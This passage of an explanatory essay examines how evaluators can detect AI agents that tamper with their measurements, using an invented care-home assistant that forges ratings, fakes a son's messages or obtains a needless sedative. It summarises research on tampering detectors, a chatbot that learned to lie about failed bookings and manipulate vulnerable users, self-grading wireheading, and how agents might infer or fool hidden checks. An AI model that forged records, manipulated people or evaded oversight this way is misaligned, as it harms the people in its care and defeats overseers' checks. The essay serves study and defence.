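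The hardest case is a contentment drug that she chooses freely when she could also have good company. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change, and the home could ask her about these before anyone proposes a drug. Her answer would carry a lot of weight, but not unlimited weight. Philosophers who write about desire use the example of an orphan brought up in a monastery, who chooses to stay a monk because he can't picture any other life. In the same way, a woman who has never felt the contentment the drug brings may be badly placed to refuse it.

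### What the readings can settle

A cross-check can show that a change is uneven, but the interpretation depends on which theory one holds. Suppose the forged messages raise the wristband score and both ratings by 2 points but leave the log where it was, which sets off the alarm as the sedative did. A hedonist might drop the log as a poor measure of how she feels. A list theorist would keep it, because real telephone calls are part of a friendship and not merely a sign of one. For the list theorist, the measurements are correct, since she is happier and still out of touch with her son. The conflict arises because the model uses one number to represent both facts.

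The check can also detect a large rise in her self-rating that isn't matched by her other measurements. Someone may have forged the entry, or she may now be rating herself by a different standard. Staff can begin by asking her what she entered and how she would now rate her condition last month.

When all four channels rise by 2, investigators can't tell from the readings whether the change was help or tampering. They would have to find out whether she had been ill, what was in the pills, who wrote the messages and what she had agreed to.

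## What have experiments with AI systems shown?

When all four channels rise together, investigators have to examine what the assistant did, not just the readings. Some AI researchers have tried to automate that step by training detectors to distinguish real success from tampering when every measurement indicates success. Others have studied AI systems that can influence the person who scores them or the signal used to score them. The detection experiments involve no people, and the studies of influence don't test these detectors, so success in one is weak evidence about the other.

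### Three measurements of a diamond

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of text examples for testing detectors. In the simplest set, each example is a short computer program that begins with a vault, a list holding one diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run a few lines of code that can add, remove or swap objects, or change how the vault works. The detector must predict whether the diamond is still there at the end.

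The program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed description of the contents. A diamond gives a shine of 5, a hardness of 5 and the word "Diamond". If the robber takes the diamond and nobody has interfered with the vault, all three measurements come out negative.

In one example, the protector puts in a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the shine function to always return 5, and rewrites the description to always mention a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements stay positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

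The researchers divide the examples into two sets. Programs in the trusted set use only simple actions that never make the measurements wrong. The untrusted set adds trickier actions, and the researchers withhold its true answers while they train the detector. This imitates an AI system whose behaviour people understand at first but not later. In the care home, the months before the assistant could edit files or draft prescriptions might serve as the trusted set.

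The researchers wrote all the tampering into the examples themselves. They didn't train any AI system to evade the detector, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against a system that had learned to evade it.

### Learning from tampering that failed

The method that did best on most of the datasets uses failed tampering as training material. On the diamond programs it works like this:

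1. The researchers train a language model to read each program and predict its three measurements, including the false ones.
2. They freeze the model and record the internal numbers it produces as it reads.
3. They train a probe, a very small classifier, on those numbers. It learns to separate the 5,000 trusted programs from about 3,000 untrusted programs whose measurements conflict, such as one with the right hardness and the wrong shine.
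4. They apply the probe to untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive, a kind it hasn't trained on.

The probe computes its score, *w*·*h* + *b*, by multiplying each internal number in the list *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adding up the results and adding a constant *b*. Training sets the weights so that trusted programs score high and conflicting ones score low.

The method depends on partial and complete tampering looking alike inside the model. A program that fakes the shine but not the hardness makes the measurements conflict. A program that fakes everything avoids the conflict but still rewrites parts of the vault, as the first program does, so a probe that learns to recognise the rewriting in the first may also recognise it in the second.

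The earlier proofs about consistent false readings still hold, because they concern tests that use only the readings. The language model also uses the actions that led to those readings. In the care home, such a detector would need the assistant's record of its actions, including the request for a sedative.

Roger and colleagues took the diamond from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has when its outputs give an incomplete picture. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the report's distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. After a perfect theft, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it's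 safe. The two give the same answers on every trusted program, so those programs alone can't determine which one training will produce. Programs with conflicting measurements provide some of the missing evidence.

### Uneven results on four datasets

The other three datasets apply the same idea to stories, edited texts and computer functions. In the stories, an AI has to earn a set profit by a deadline but sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote the stories and supplied both the measurements and the true answers.

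| Dataset | What the detector has to find out | Measurements | Does failed tampering leave strong evidence? | How the probe did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, description | Yes | Much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI make its profit? | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | Yes | Best of the methods, but imperfect |
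| Text properties | Did the text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Positive emotion, predictions and a film reference in the edited text | No | Better than baselines, but well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | Is the function correct? | Five to ten test cases | No | No better than baselines |

The baselines are simpler approaches, such as training a model on the trusted cases and hoping it generalises. Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

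Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, report original scores of 0.95 for the diamonds and 0.86 for the stories. When they ran the probe again, it scored 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect that random differences in training the underlying model explain the gap, and they advise against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

That gap affects how many fakes an evaluator would catch. Suppose the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator accepts false alarms on 5% of the real positives. On the stories, an AUROC of 0.86 means catching about 45% of the fakes, and 0.961 means catching about 80%. On the diamonds, the two AUROCs correspond to 75% and 92%. As with the earlier checks, most alarms would still be false if tampering were rare.

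The methods' failure on the functions has at least two possible explanations. The first is that many functions with innocent mistakes pass some tests and fail others, so conflicting results aren't evidence of tampering, and a probe trained on them may learn to detect ordinary errors. For example, one function should add two numbers but doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The second is that the language model was poor at predicting the test results, which Roger and colleagues consider the main reason every method scored low. They couldn't tell whether the failures revealed a weakness in their methods or in the datasets.

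The final test on the diamonds also left out programs in which the diamond was safe but someone had tampered with a measurement. The published scores therefore don't cover mixed cases, such as a care-home assistant arranging a real visit and also inflating the evening's rating.

### Would the method work on a person?

It might for forged records, because an assistant that learns to forge will probably make clumsy attempts first, and a forged self-rating that conflicts with the nurse's form is the kind of example the probe needs. Changes to the resident herself are harder, as these invented evenings show. Each set of readings lists the wristband first, then the self-rating, the nurse's rating and the log.

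| Untrusted evening | Change in the four channels | How the probe's training would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged self-rating | (0, 2, 0, 0) | As tampering, correctly |
| Visit from a friend | (0, 2, 1, 1) | As tampering, wrongly |
| Half a dose of the sedative, with walks | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Left out, because the channels agree |
| Full dose of the sedative, with walks | (2, 2, 2, 2) | Left out, and the probe has to judge it later |

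A partly successful forgery contradicts the honest channels, but a partly successful change to the person may only produce a smaller improvement on which the channels still agree. The probe would then have no examples of the tampering that is most important to detect, and it might learn to flag visits instead. Honest channels often disagree in the care home, so it seems closer to the function dataset than to the diamond dataset.

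Some botched changes would leave evidence, such as missed meals in the log after too high a dose of the sedative. Roger and colleagues accept that some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail.

They also hope to use a second difference between real and fake success. When the diamond is in the vault, all three measurements are positive because of the diamond. After tampering, they are positive for some other reason, and a detector might detect that change. But in the care home, a visit and a sedative can both raise the readings by changing the resident's state. The readings then agree for the same reason in both cases, and the cases differ only in what changed her state. A model that read the assistant's actions could represent that difference, but it would also need to distinguish a needless sedative from a useful antidepressant.

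When examples of failed tampering are scarce, Roger and colleagues suggest having people produce some on purpose. Programmers can simulate as many vault break-ins as they need, but a care home can't give residents drugs they don't need to create training data. Records of past prescribing errors might supply a few cases.

One published objection to this line of work is that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect their approach to suit concrete, short-term outcomes that humans can judge clearly, such as whether a power plant has generated electricity. They also note that some outcomes may be hard or expensive to measure redundantly. Wellbeing is a poor fit for the approach because it develops over years and people disagree about what it is.

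### Detectors that don't need a conflict

Daniels and colleagues tested an alternative called ACE, which doesn't use conflicting measurements. It trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted cases, then pushes them to disagree confidently about the untrusted cases where their answers already differ most. Ideally, one classifier tracks the measurements and the other tracks the diamond. The tampering in these datasets only makes bad outcomes look good, so when the classifiers disagree, the researchers use the one that answers "no".

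On the diamonds, ACE's AUROC came within about 0.01 of the probe's. On the stories, ACE clearly beat the simple baselines but didn't match the probe. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could help against an agent too sophisticated to leave traces of failed tampering, and the half dose is difficult because it lacks such traces too.

ACE needs an assumption about how often the two classifiers should disagree. The researchers set the minimum at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. A care home wouldn't know the true share of fake positives in its own data. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers can disagree about something irrelevant. With the resident's data, one might track her condition while the other tracked the staff rota, and someone would still have to work out which one tracked her condition.

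Another approach is to look for unusual activity inside the model without assuming what tampering looks like. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. They then built detectors from easy questions that the models had answered normally. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

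An earlier version of the test used only two names, Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, which supported their suspicion that the detectors had partly recognised the name rather than the faulty reasoning. In a care home, a detector could make a similar mistake if the assistant received new permissions in the same week that a new night nurse started.

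### Training on users' approval

The second line of research concerns systems that can change the judgement of whoever scores them. A well-known early experiment appears in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, talked to simulated users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked.

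Approval of the chatbot rose, and it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it.

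The false booking is a case of tampering through the person, because the user who gives the thumbs up believes the ticket exists. Comparing that rating with the airline's records would expose the lie. The encouragement to take drugs has no equivalent record, because the user gets the answer they wanted and the harm may come much later.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with almost everyone else. If the manipulation lowered each vulnerable user's wellbeing by one standard deviation, the average across all users would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, so a cross-check would have to compare the channels for each person separately.

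Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the original, so they agreed with the users' approval. The measurements conflicted only when the researchers used another language model to check for the specific harms. They also tried using language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. That helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

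The experiment shows that rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can produce manipulation when some users reward manipulation, but it can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. In one setting, for example, users who take a harmful action always enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly.

### Approval and autonomy in real conversations

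In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. An automated tool rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions and take actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

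Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The milder, more ordinary cases resemble the comforting lie in the care home. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including emojis and instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent the messages largely unchanged.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations rated as a moderate or severe risk to the user's autonomy had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, for all three kinds of risk.

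This is evidence that the two measures conflict, but not that every flagged conversation caused harm. The tool rated the potential for harm from the transcript alone, which usually didn't show what the user did next. People who press a rating button may differ from those who don't, and some may knowingly prefer to let a chatbot decide. A few later conversations do show regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot wrote that the words hadn't really been theirs.

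A second automated judge didn't reliably correct the users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during a chatbot's training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on invented prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that put the user's autonomy at greater risk. Adding its score to the user's rating would give the evaluator two measures that could be wrong in the same way.

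### Trials that measure several outcomes

Conversation logs can't show how people fare after they close the app, so some researchers follow users over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

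People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four outcomes. The outcomes therefore conflicted with the amount of use, which a company might take as a sign of satisfaction. An agent rewarded for the time people spent with it would have scored highest with the people who were doing worst. However, the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so loneliness may have led people to chat more, rather than chatting having made them lonelier.

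The same person also filled in the questionnaires for all four outcomes, so agreement among the answers is weaker evidence than a matching account from someone else, such as a friend.

Self-reports can still diverge from each other, as mood and psychosocial health did in the earlier experiment with a relationship-seeking AI. Neither study tested whether a cross-check could identify which individual users a chatbot had harmed, and average differences between groups don't show whether it could.

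### Signals that an agent can fill itself

Some experiments involve no person and let the agent set its own score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. "Wireheading" means manipulating the source of one's own reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.

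When its reward depended on its own grades, Llama-3.1-8B learned to grade its one-sentence summaries at about 0.95 out of 1, although they scored only about 0.05 on an outside measure of quality. When the reward depended on the outside measure instead, that score reached about 0.20. This is the simplest form of channel tampering, and comparing the two scores reveals it.

More than half of the gap could be plain overconfidence, though. In a third version of the experiment, the model graded itself but the grade had no effect on its reward. Its grades still exceeded the summaries' measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when grades were the reward. On arithmetic and on judging the tone of film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation.

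Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a satisfaction signal closer to wellbeing. In a simple computer game, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's total drive is

*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²

where each *h* is the level of one need. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent earns a reward equal to any fall in *D*. If *D* rises, it loses the same amount.

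Metoyer then added a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns 0.75, but pressing it repeatedly earns nothing more overall, because the agent loses as much while the needs grow back as it gains from the next press. Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't exceed 0.75. Reaching the goal quickly earns almost 1 on top of that. The best plan is therefore to press the button once or twice and finish the game.

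The agents didn't learn that plan. They learned to finish the game in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in 2 of 80 with it. In a second game the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn rather than found a clever way to get the highest reward. Limiting how much the agents could gain from tampering didn't protect the task.

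The reset action satisfies all three needs at once, so comparing them would reveal no conflict. The problem is visible because the game is unfinished, but a care home has no equally clear sign that the resident's life has not improved.

Penalizing the agent 0.1 for each press restored learning in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Metoyer could penalize tampering because the game had a single button for it. Developers of the care-home assistant would first have to decide which of its many actions count as tampering, and some, such as requesting a sedative, are sometimes good care.

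Selecting the reward carefully didn't help either. For *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used search programs to try 240 combinations of needs and keep those that best helped agents learn in games without a reset action. One of the selected rewards gave an average success rate of 0.83 during training on the key-and-door game. When Metoyer retrained agents on the same reward with a free reset action available, the average fell to 0.14, lower than for agents without artificial needs. A care home that tested its assistant's reward before letting the assistant draft prescriptions could get a similarly misleading result.

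## What other evidence helps when every measurement agrees?

To find out what caused a rise in all four channels, an evaluator can start with the assistant's own actions.

### Records of the agent's actions

Records of the intervention can help. The readings didn't conflict after the sedative was given, but there was a request for it with a doctor's signature, and the assistant's outbox held copies of the messages signed with the son's name. An evaluator can use these records however evenly the change moved the measurements, because reading them doesn't involve comparing channels. Where the records may be incomplete, the evaluator can test for the intervention directly. A blood test would find the sedative, just as drug screens find sulfonylureas and isotope tests find manufactured testosterone, and a call to the son would establish whether he wrote the messages.

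The record has to cover everything the assistant can use to influence her: the requests it drafts, the messages it sends, what it says to her, and the numbers it puts on her screen. Separate software has to write the record, because an assistant that can edit it can falsify it as easily as it can falsify a rating.

Staff can't read all of that, but they can read a random sample. If they review a share *s* of evenings and the assistant tampers on *k* of them, the chance that they review at least one of those is

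1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*.

If staff review a tenth of evenings, the chance that they read at least one record affected by tampering is 10% for a single act, 52% for a week of it and 96% for 30 evenings. They could still miss the tampering in a record they read, because a request for a sedative the patient doesn't need looks much like a request for one she does. The reviewer therefore also has to check the claim of restlessness against the nurse's notes from before the drug was given.

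Conversation is harder to review. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to reply once that the other person is probably just busy. After weeks of such replies, the user may still not have faced the situation honestly, even though no single reply looks wrong. The assistant's true remarks about grown-up children who seldom call would also pass if each were checked separately, so someone has to read weeks of conversation together.

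The record should also include the instructions given to the assistant. *CogManip* (2026), which covers manipulation in longer conversations, tested models with extra goals, such as keeping the user talking or making the user more dependent. These goals significantly changed the mix of manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used but barely changed GPT-5.4's main risk score. Manipulation also occurred without such goals, so harmless instructions don't rule out manipulation.

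### Measurements the agent can't reach or doesn't see

Anaesthetists can ask a paralysed patient to squeeze a hand because they have kept the paralysing drug out of that arm. In the care home, the son can similarly help detect the forged messages, because nothing the assistant tells his mother changes what he knows. But he can't tell whether she was given a sedative. To choose an unaffected source, the evaluator needs some idea of what the assistant may have done.

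Holding back a measurement takes less foresight. Suppose a visiting psychologist asks the resident for her daily rating on paper once a week, and keeps the answers out of the reward and where the assistant can't read them. An assistant that stores an 8 in place of her 4 gains nothing by changing the paper answer too, so if changing it would take any effort, the assistant has a reason to leave it alone. The mismatch then exposes the forgery. The consistency penalty described earlier instead gave the assistant a reason to make the channels agree.

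The assistant can fool the hidden measurement by accident, even if it has no reason to. A sedated resident feels calm no matter who asks her, so the drug changes her answer on paper too. Similarly, a thief who hangs a picture in front of one ceiling camera may also block a hidden camera beside it.

Adding more measurements to the reward can make this worse. Forging eight files is harder than forging one, and at some point it becomes easier to change the resident herself, which changes all eight measurements and probably the hidden one as well. The home should therefore keep a different kind of evidence out of the reward, such as whether her son has visited, rather than a ninth reading of her mood.

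Secrecy may also fail. The assistant might infer that the questionnaire exists from the psychologist's invoices or from something the resident says. It might also know from its training data that care homes run hidden checks, and prepare for one without knowing what it is.

Even a check that stays secret loses value each time the developers use it to reject an assistant and train another. Here is an example with invented figures:

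| Training method | Honest assistants | Forge only the visible ratings | Fool the hidden check too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% | 20% |

The developers don't know which kind of method they have and initially consider the two equally likely. An assistant that passes the hidden check has an 82% chance of being honest if it is the first one they train, 50% if it passes after one failure, and 36% after two, because each failure is evidence that the method is bad. These figures assume that the developers train each assistant from scratch in the same way. If they instead adjust the training until the mismatch disappears, they may be teaching the assistant to fool the check.

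### Withdrawing the influence and asking again

Staff can also stop whatever the assistant has been doing and see what happens, as in the DART-AD trial, which replaced antipsychotics with a placebo. If the resident is just as settled without the sedative, she no longer needs it. If she gets worse, the result is harder to interpret. Her distress could be the return of an illness the drug was treating, an effect of stopping the drug, or ordinary loneliness that the drug had masked.

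Asking her whether she wants it back may not help either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

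Attachment, by contrast, grew. People felt sadder about the conversations ending as the month went on, especially with the relationship-seeking versions and in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Those versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If the resident had been talking to such a chatbot and begged to have it back, staff would learn that she was attached to it, but not that it had done her any good.

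### Randomising who receives the help

The same trial assigned chatbots at random, so lonely people couldn't choose the warmer one and their loneliness can't explain the differences between the groups. The relationship-seeking versions lifted mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 just after a conversation. After a month, their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The researchers also randomised the topic, and people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

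A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later. People weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence.

A care home with 40 residents could give the assistant to 20 of them, chosen at random. If residents' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.63. An average gain of 2 points would be more than three times that, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. An infection or a strict new nurse would also affect both groups about equally, whereas a lasting disturbance can look like tampering when only one resident's channels are compared.

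But the sedative or a forged file would pass this test as easily as a visit from a friend, because the assistant caused the rise in all three cases. Randomisation shows that the assistant caused the change in the measurements, but whether the change is good depends on which outcomes the researchers measure and on what one thinks a good life is.

An average can also hide harm to a few people, such as the 2% of simulated users whom a chatbot learned to manipulate in the earlier experiment. It would also be unethical to randomly assign residents to drugs they don't need. Staff could randomise the timing of harmless suggestions, but those least need testing.

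### Outcomes that real help shouldn't change

Epidemiologists often can't assign treatments at random, so they look for bias by checking an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, recommended this for observational studies. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that the treatment must not cause this control outcome, and that the control outcome must be open to the same bias as the outcome of interest.

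Each week, the resident in the care home could rate the same written account of a stranger's day, which the assistant can't improve. If her ratings of the stranger's day and her own day both rise from 4 to 6, she has probably started to use the scale more generously. A software fault that added 2 points to every entry would have the same effect on both ratings.

The control detects only a general bias. An assistant that forges her rating of her own day has no reason to change her rating of the stranger's day, and a sedative might not change it either. The first condition may also not hold here, because a woman recovering from depression may rate a stranger's day higher, and her improvement would then look like bias.

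Bots and colleagues also describe a method that uses dozens of controls to estimate how much bias to expect. Suppose that after the assistant arrives, the resident's ratings of 40 unrelated things rise by an average of 0.8 points. After an allowance for random error, these rises have a standard deviation of 0.4. Her rating of her own day rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Taken alone, that is four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. Measured against the controls, it becomes

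(2 − 0.8) / √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.9

which just misses the usual threshold of 1.96. The adjustment prevents some false claims of improvement but also hides some real ones.

An unchanged control doesn't prove that there is no bias. There may be too few ratings to detect a change, or two biases may cancel out. No one can directly test whether the control shares the main outcome's bias, either. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers gave a reason for expecting the bias to be shared. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) add in *Negative controls* that a control can change because of a different bias that doesn't affect the main result.

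### Waiting for the outcome

Some evidence comes only with time. Staff could track whether the resident still dresses herself and finds her way to the dining room, whether she keeps up with friends, how long she lives, and whether she is later glad about what the assistant did. A false sleep score that cheers her up at breakfast is unlikely to affect any of these outcomes.

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. The training and testing would use outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards a person's goals, with follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar case and looks for long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency.

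The delay makes such outcomes hard to learn from. If the care-home assistant makes ten decisions a day and the home assesses the resident after six months, there are about 1,800 decisions and one result. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways round this, from least to most demanding. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty. The second trains a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The third waits for the outcomes and then compares whole conversations.

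The two cheaper methods bring back the original problem, because they give the assistant an immediate score that it may be able to raise without improving the later outcome. Their scores might still be better than approval. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested sometimes favoured replies that could weaken the user's autonomy, but not strongly. Sharma and colleagues still doubt that a model trained on immediate satisfaction will reliably reduce that risk, and suggest explicitly rewarding support for autonomy.

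Judging an agent over a longer period can also make manipulation more rewarding. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points. That video converts him, and he loves the later ones, which earn 100 points each. The system's total is -100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

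Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans this way will choose clickbait, which earns a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, while a system that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Bob's case also shows the weakness of asking people at the end whether they are glad. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so an agent rewarded according to his final verdict has a reason to convert him at once, and waiting another year before asking wouldn't help. Waiting also wouldn't reveal a contentment drug that never wears off. If the drug leaves the resident able to dress, walk and live as long as before, measuring her function and survival won't reveal it either.

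### Designs that give the agent nothing to gain

Some researchers would rather remove the incentive to tamper than detect tampering. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for designs that remove this incentive, using causal influence diagrams like the earlier one of the care home. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward, so developers can remove the incentive by breaking the path.

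Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The system then earns nothing for changing the user's opinions, but still earns a reward for showing posts the original user would like. For the model to reflect those original tastes, its training data must not include the effects of earlier posts.

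The home could do the same for some decisions, using a model of the resident's tastes on the day she arrived to score a concert or a card game. But if she arrived withdrawn and the assistant made her want company again, that change would not raise its score.

Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general method, in which developers give the agent no credit for effects that pass through a protected part of the world. For a single decision, the agent ordinarily earns *R*(*a*, *z*), where *a* is its action and *z* is the state of the protected part afterwards. Under the new rule it earns

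*R*(*a*, *z*₀)

where *z*₀ is the state that the protected part would have had after some default action. Developers can estimate *z*₀ by simulating a policy that they trust, by assuming a typical course of change, or by freezing the protected part as it is.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the developers protect the person's position by fixing it at "on the path", the short path is worth 0 in the agent's calculation whatever it does, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

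The second test was a simulated recommender system, in which users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Protecting the users' preferences slowed but didn't stop their drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if such side effects are usually harmless.

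### Help has to pass through the mind

Much of what improves a lonely woman's life does so by changing how she feels. If the developers protected her whole underlying state, the assistant could do nothing but edit files, so this invented example assumes they protect only her mind. Changes in pulse and recovered strength count as bodily effects, and everything else that happens to her passes through her mind.

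| What the assistant does | Change in the four channels | Ordinary reward | Reward with her mind protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits her stored rating | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arranges a visit from a friend | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gets her a sedative | (2, 2, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gets her chest infection treated | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Each row lists the wristband first and the log last. Treating the infection is still the best action. The friend's visit now gets no reward, while the sedative keeps a third of its reward because it slows her pulse directly. The forged rating keeps its whole reward because it doesn't act through her mind, although a cross-check could catch the forgery.

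Protecting a smaller part of her mind, such as her beliefs about her son, would remove the reward for the forged messages and also for persuading him to write. In the diagrams, both act through the same belief, though it is true only when he actually writes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what to protect is a complicated ethical choice. Outside a simulation, developers would also struggle to estimate what her beliefs would have been without the assistant.

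Carroll and colleagues approach the problem by asking whose judgement should set the reward when the agent can change the person who judges. They compare eight answers and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or forbids too much. Five of them bear most directly on the care home:

| Whose judgement sets the reward | What happens in the care home |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
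| Hers at the end | The assistant gains from any influence that leaves her approving |
| Hers at the start | If depression has led her to refuse company, the assistant helps her to avoid it |
| Hers as she would have become without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping her to want something better |
| That of every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing | The assistant may be unable to do anything |

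The last rule would permit treating the chest infection, which every version of her would presumably welcome. It would forbid the contentment drug if she objects now, even if she would be grateful later. But a woman deep in grief may not want to feel better yet, and her objection alone could block a therapist she would later thank.

Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, including tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, exist mainly to influence people. They don't think a formula can settle which influence is legitimate, so the choice still depends on criteria such as consent and truthfulness, which people disagree about. They also note that people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled that question.

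### The price of watching more closely

Most of these remedies involve collecting more information about the resident, and some of that information would help an assistant manipulate her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised systems but warns that a model with information about someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities can identify which appeals are most likely to succeed. A transcript that lets a reviewer spot pressure on the resident also shows which kind of pressure works. The home should therefore keep the evidence for its checks away from the assistant where it can, but the assistant needs some information about her friends and health to plan her week.

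People also reveal a lot with little encouragement. In the four-week chatbot trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and the relationship-seeking versions raised it slightly. A resident who chats freely in the evening and the friend she talks about may not have agreed to let a reviewer read the conversation.

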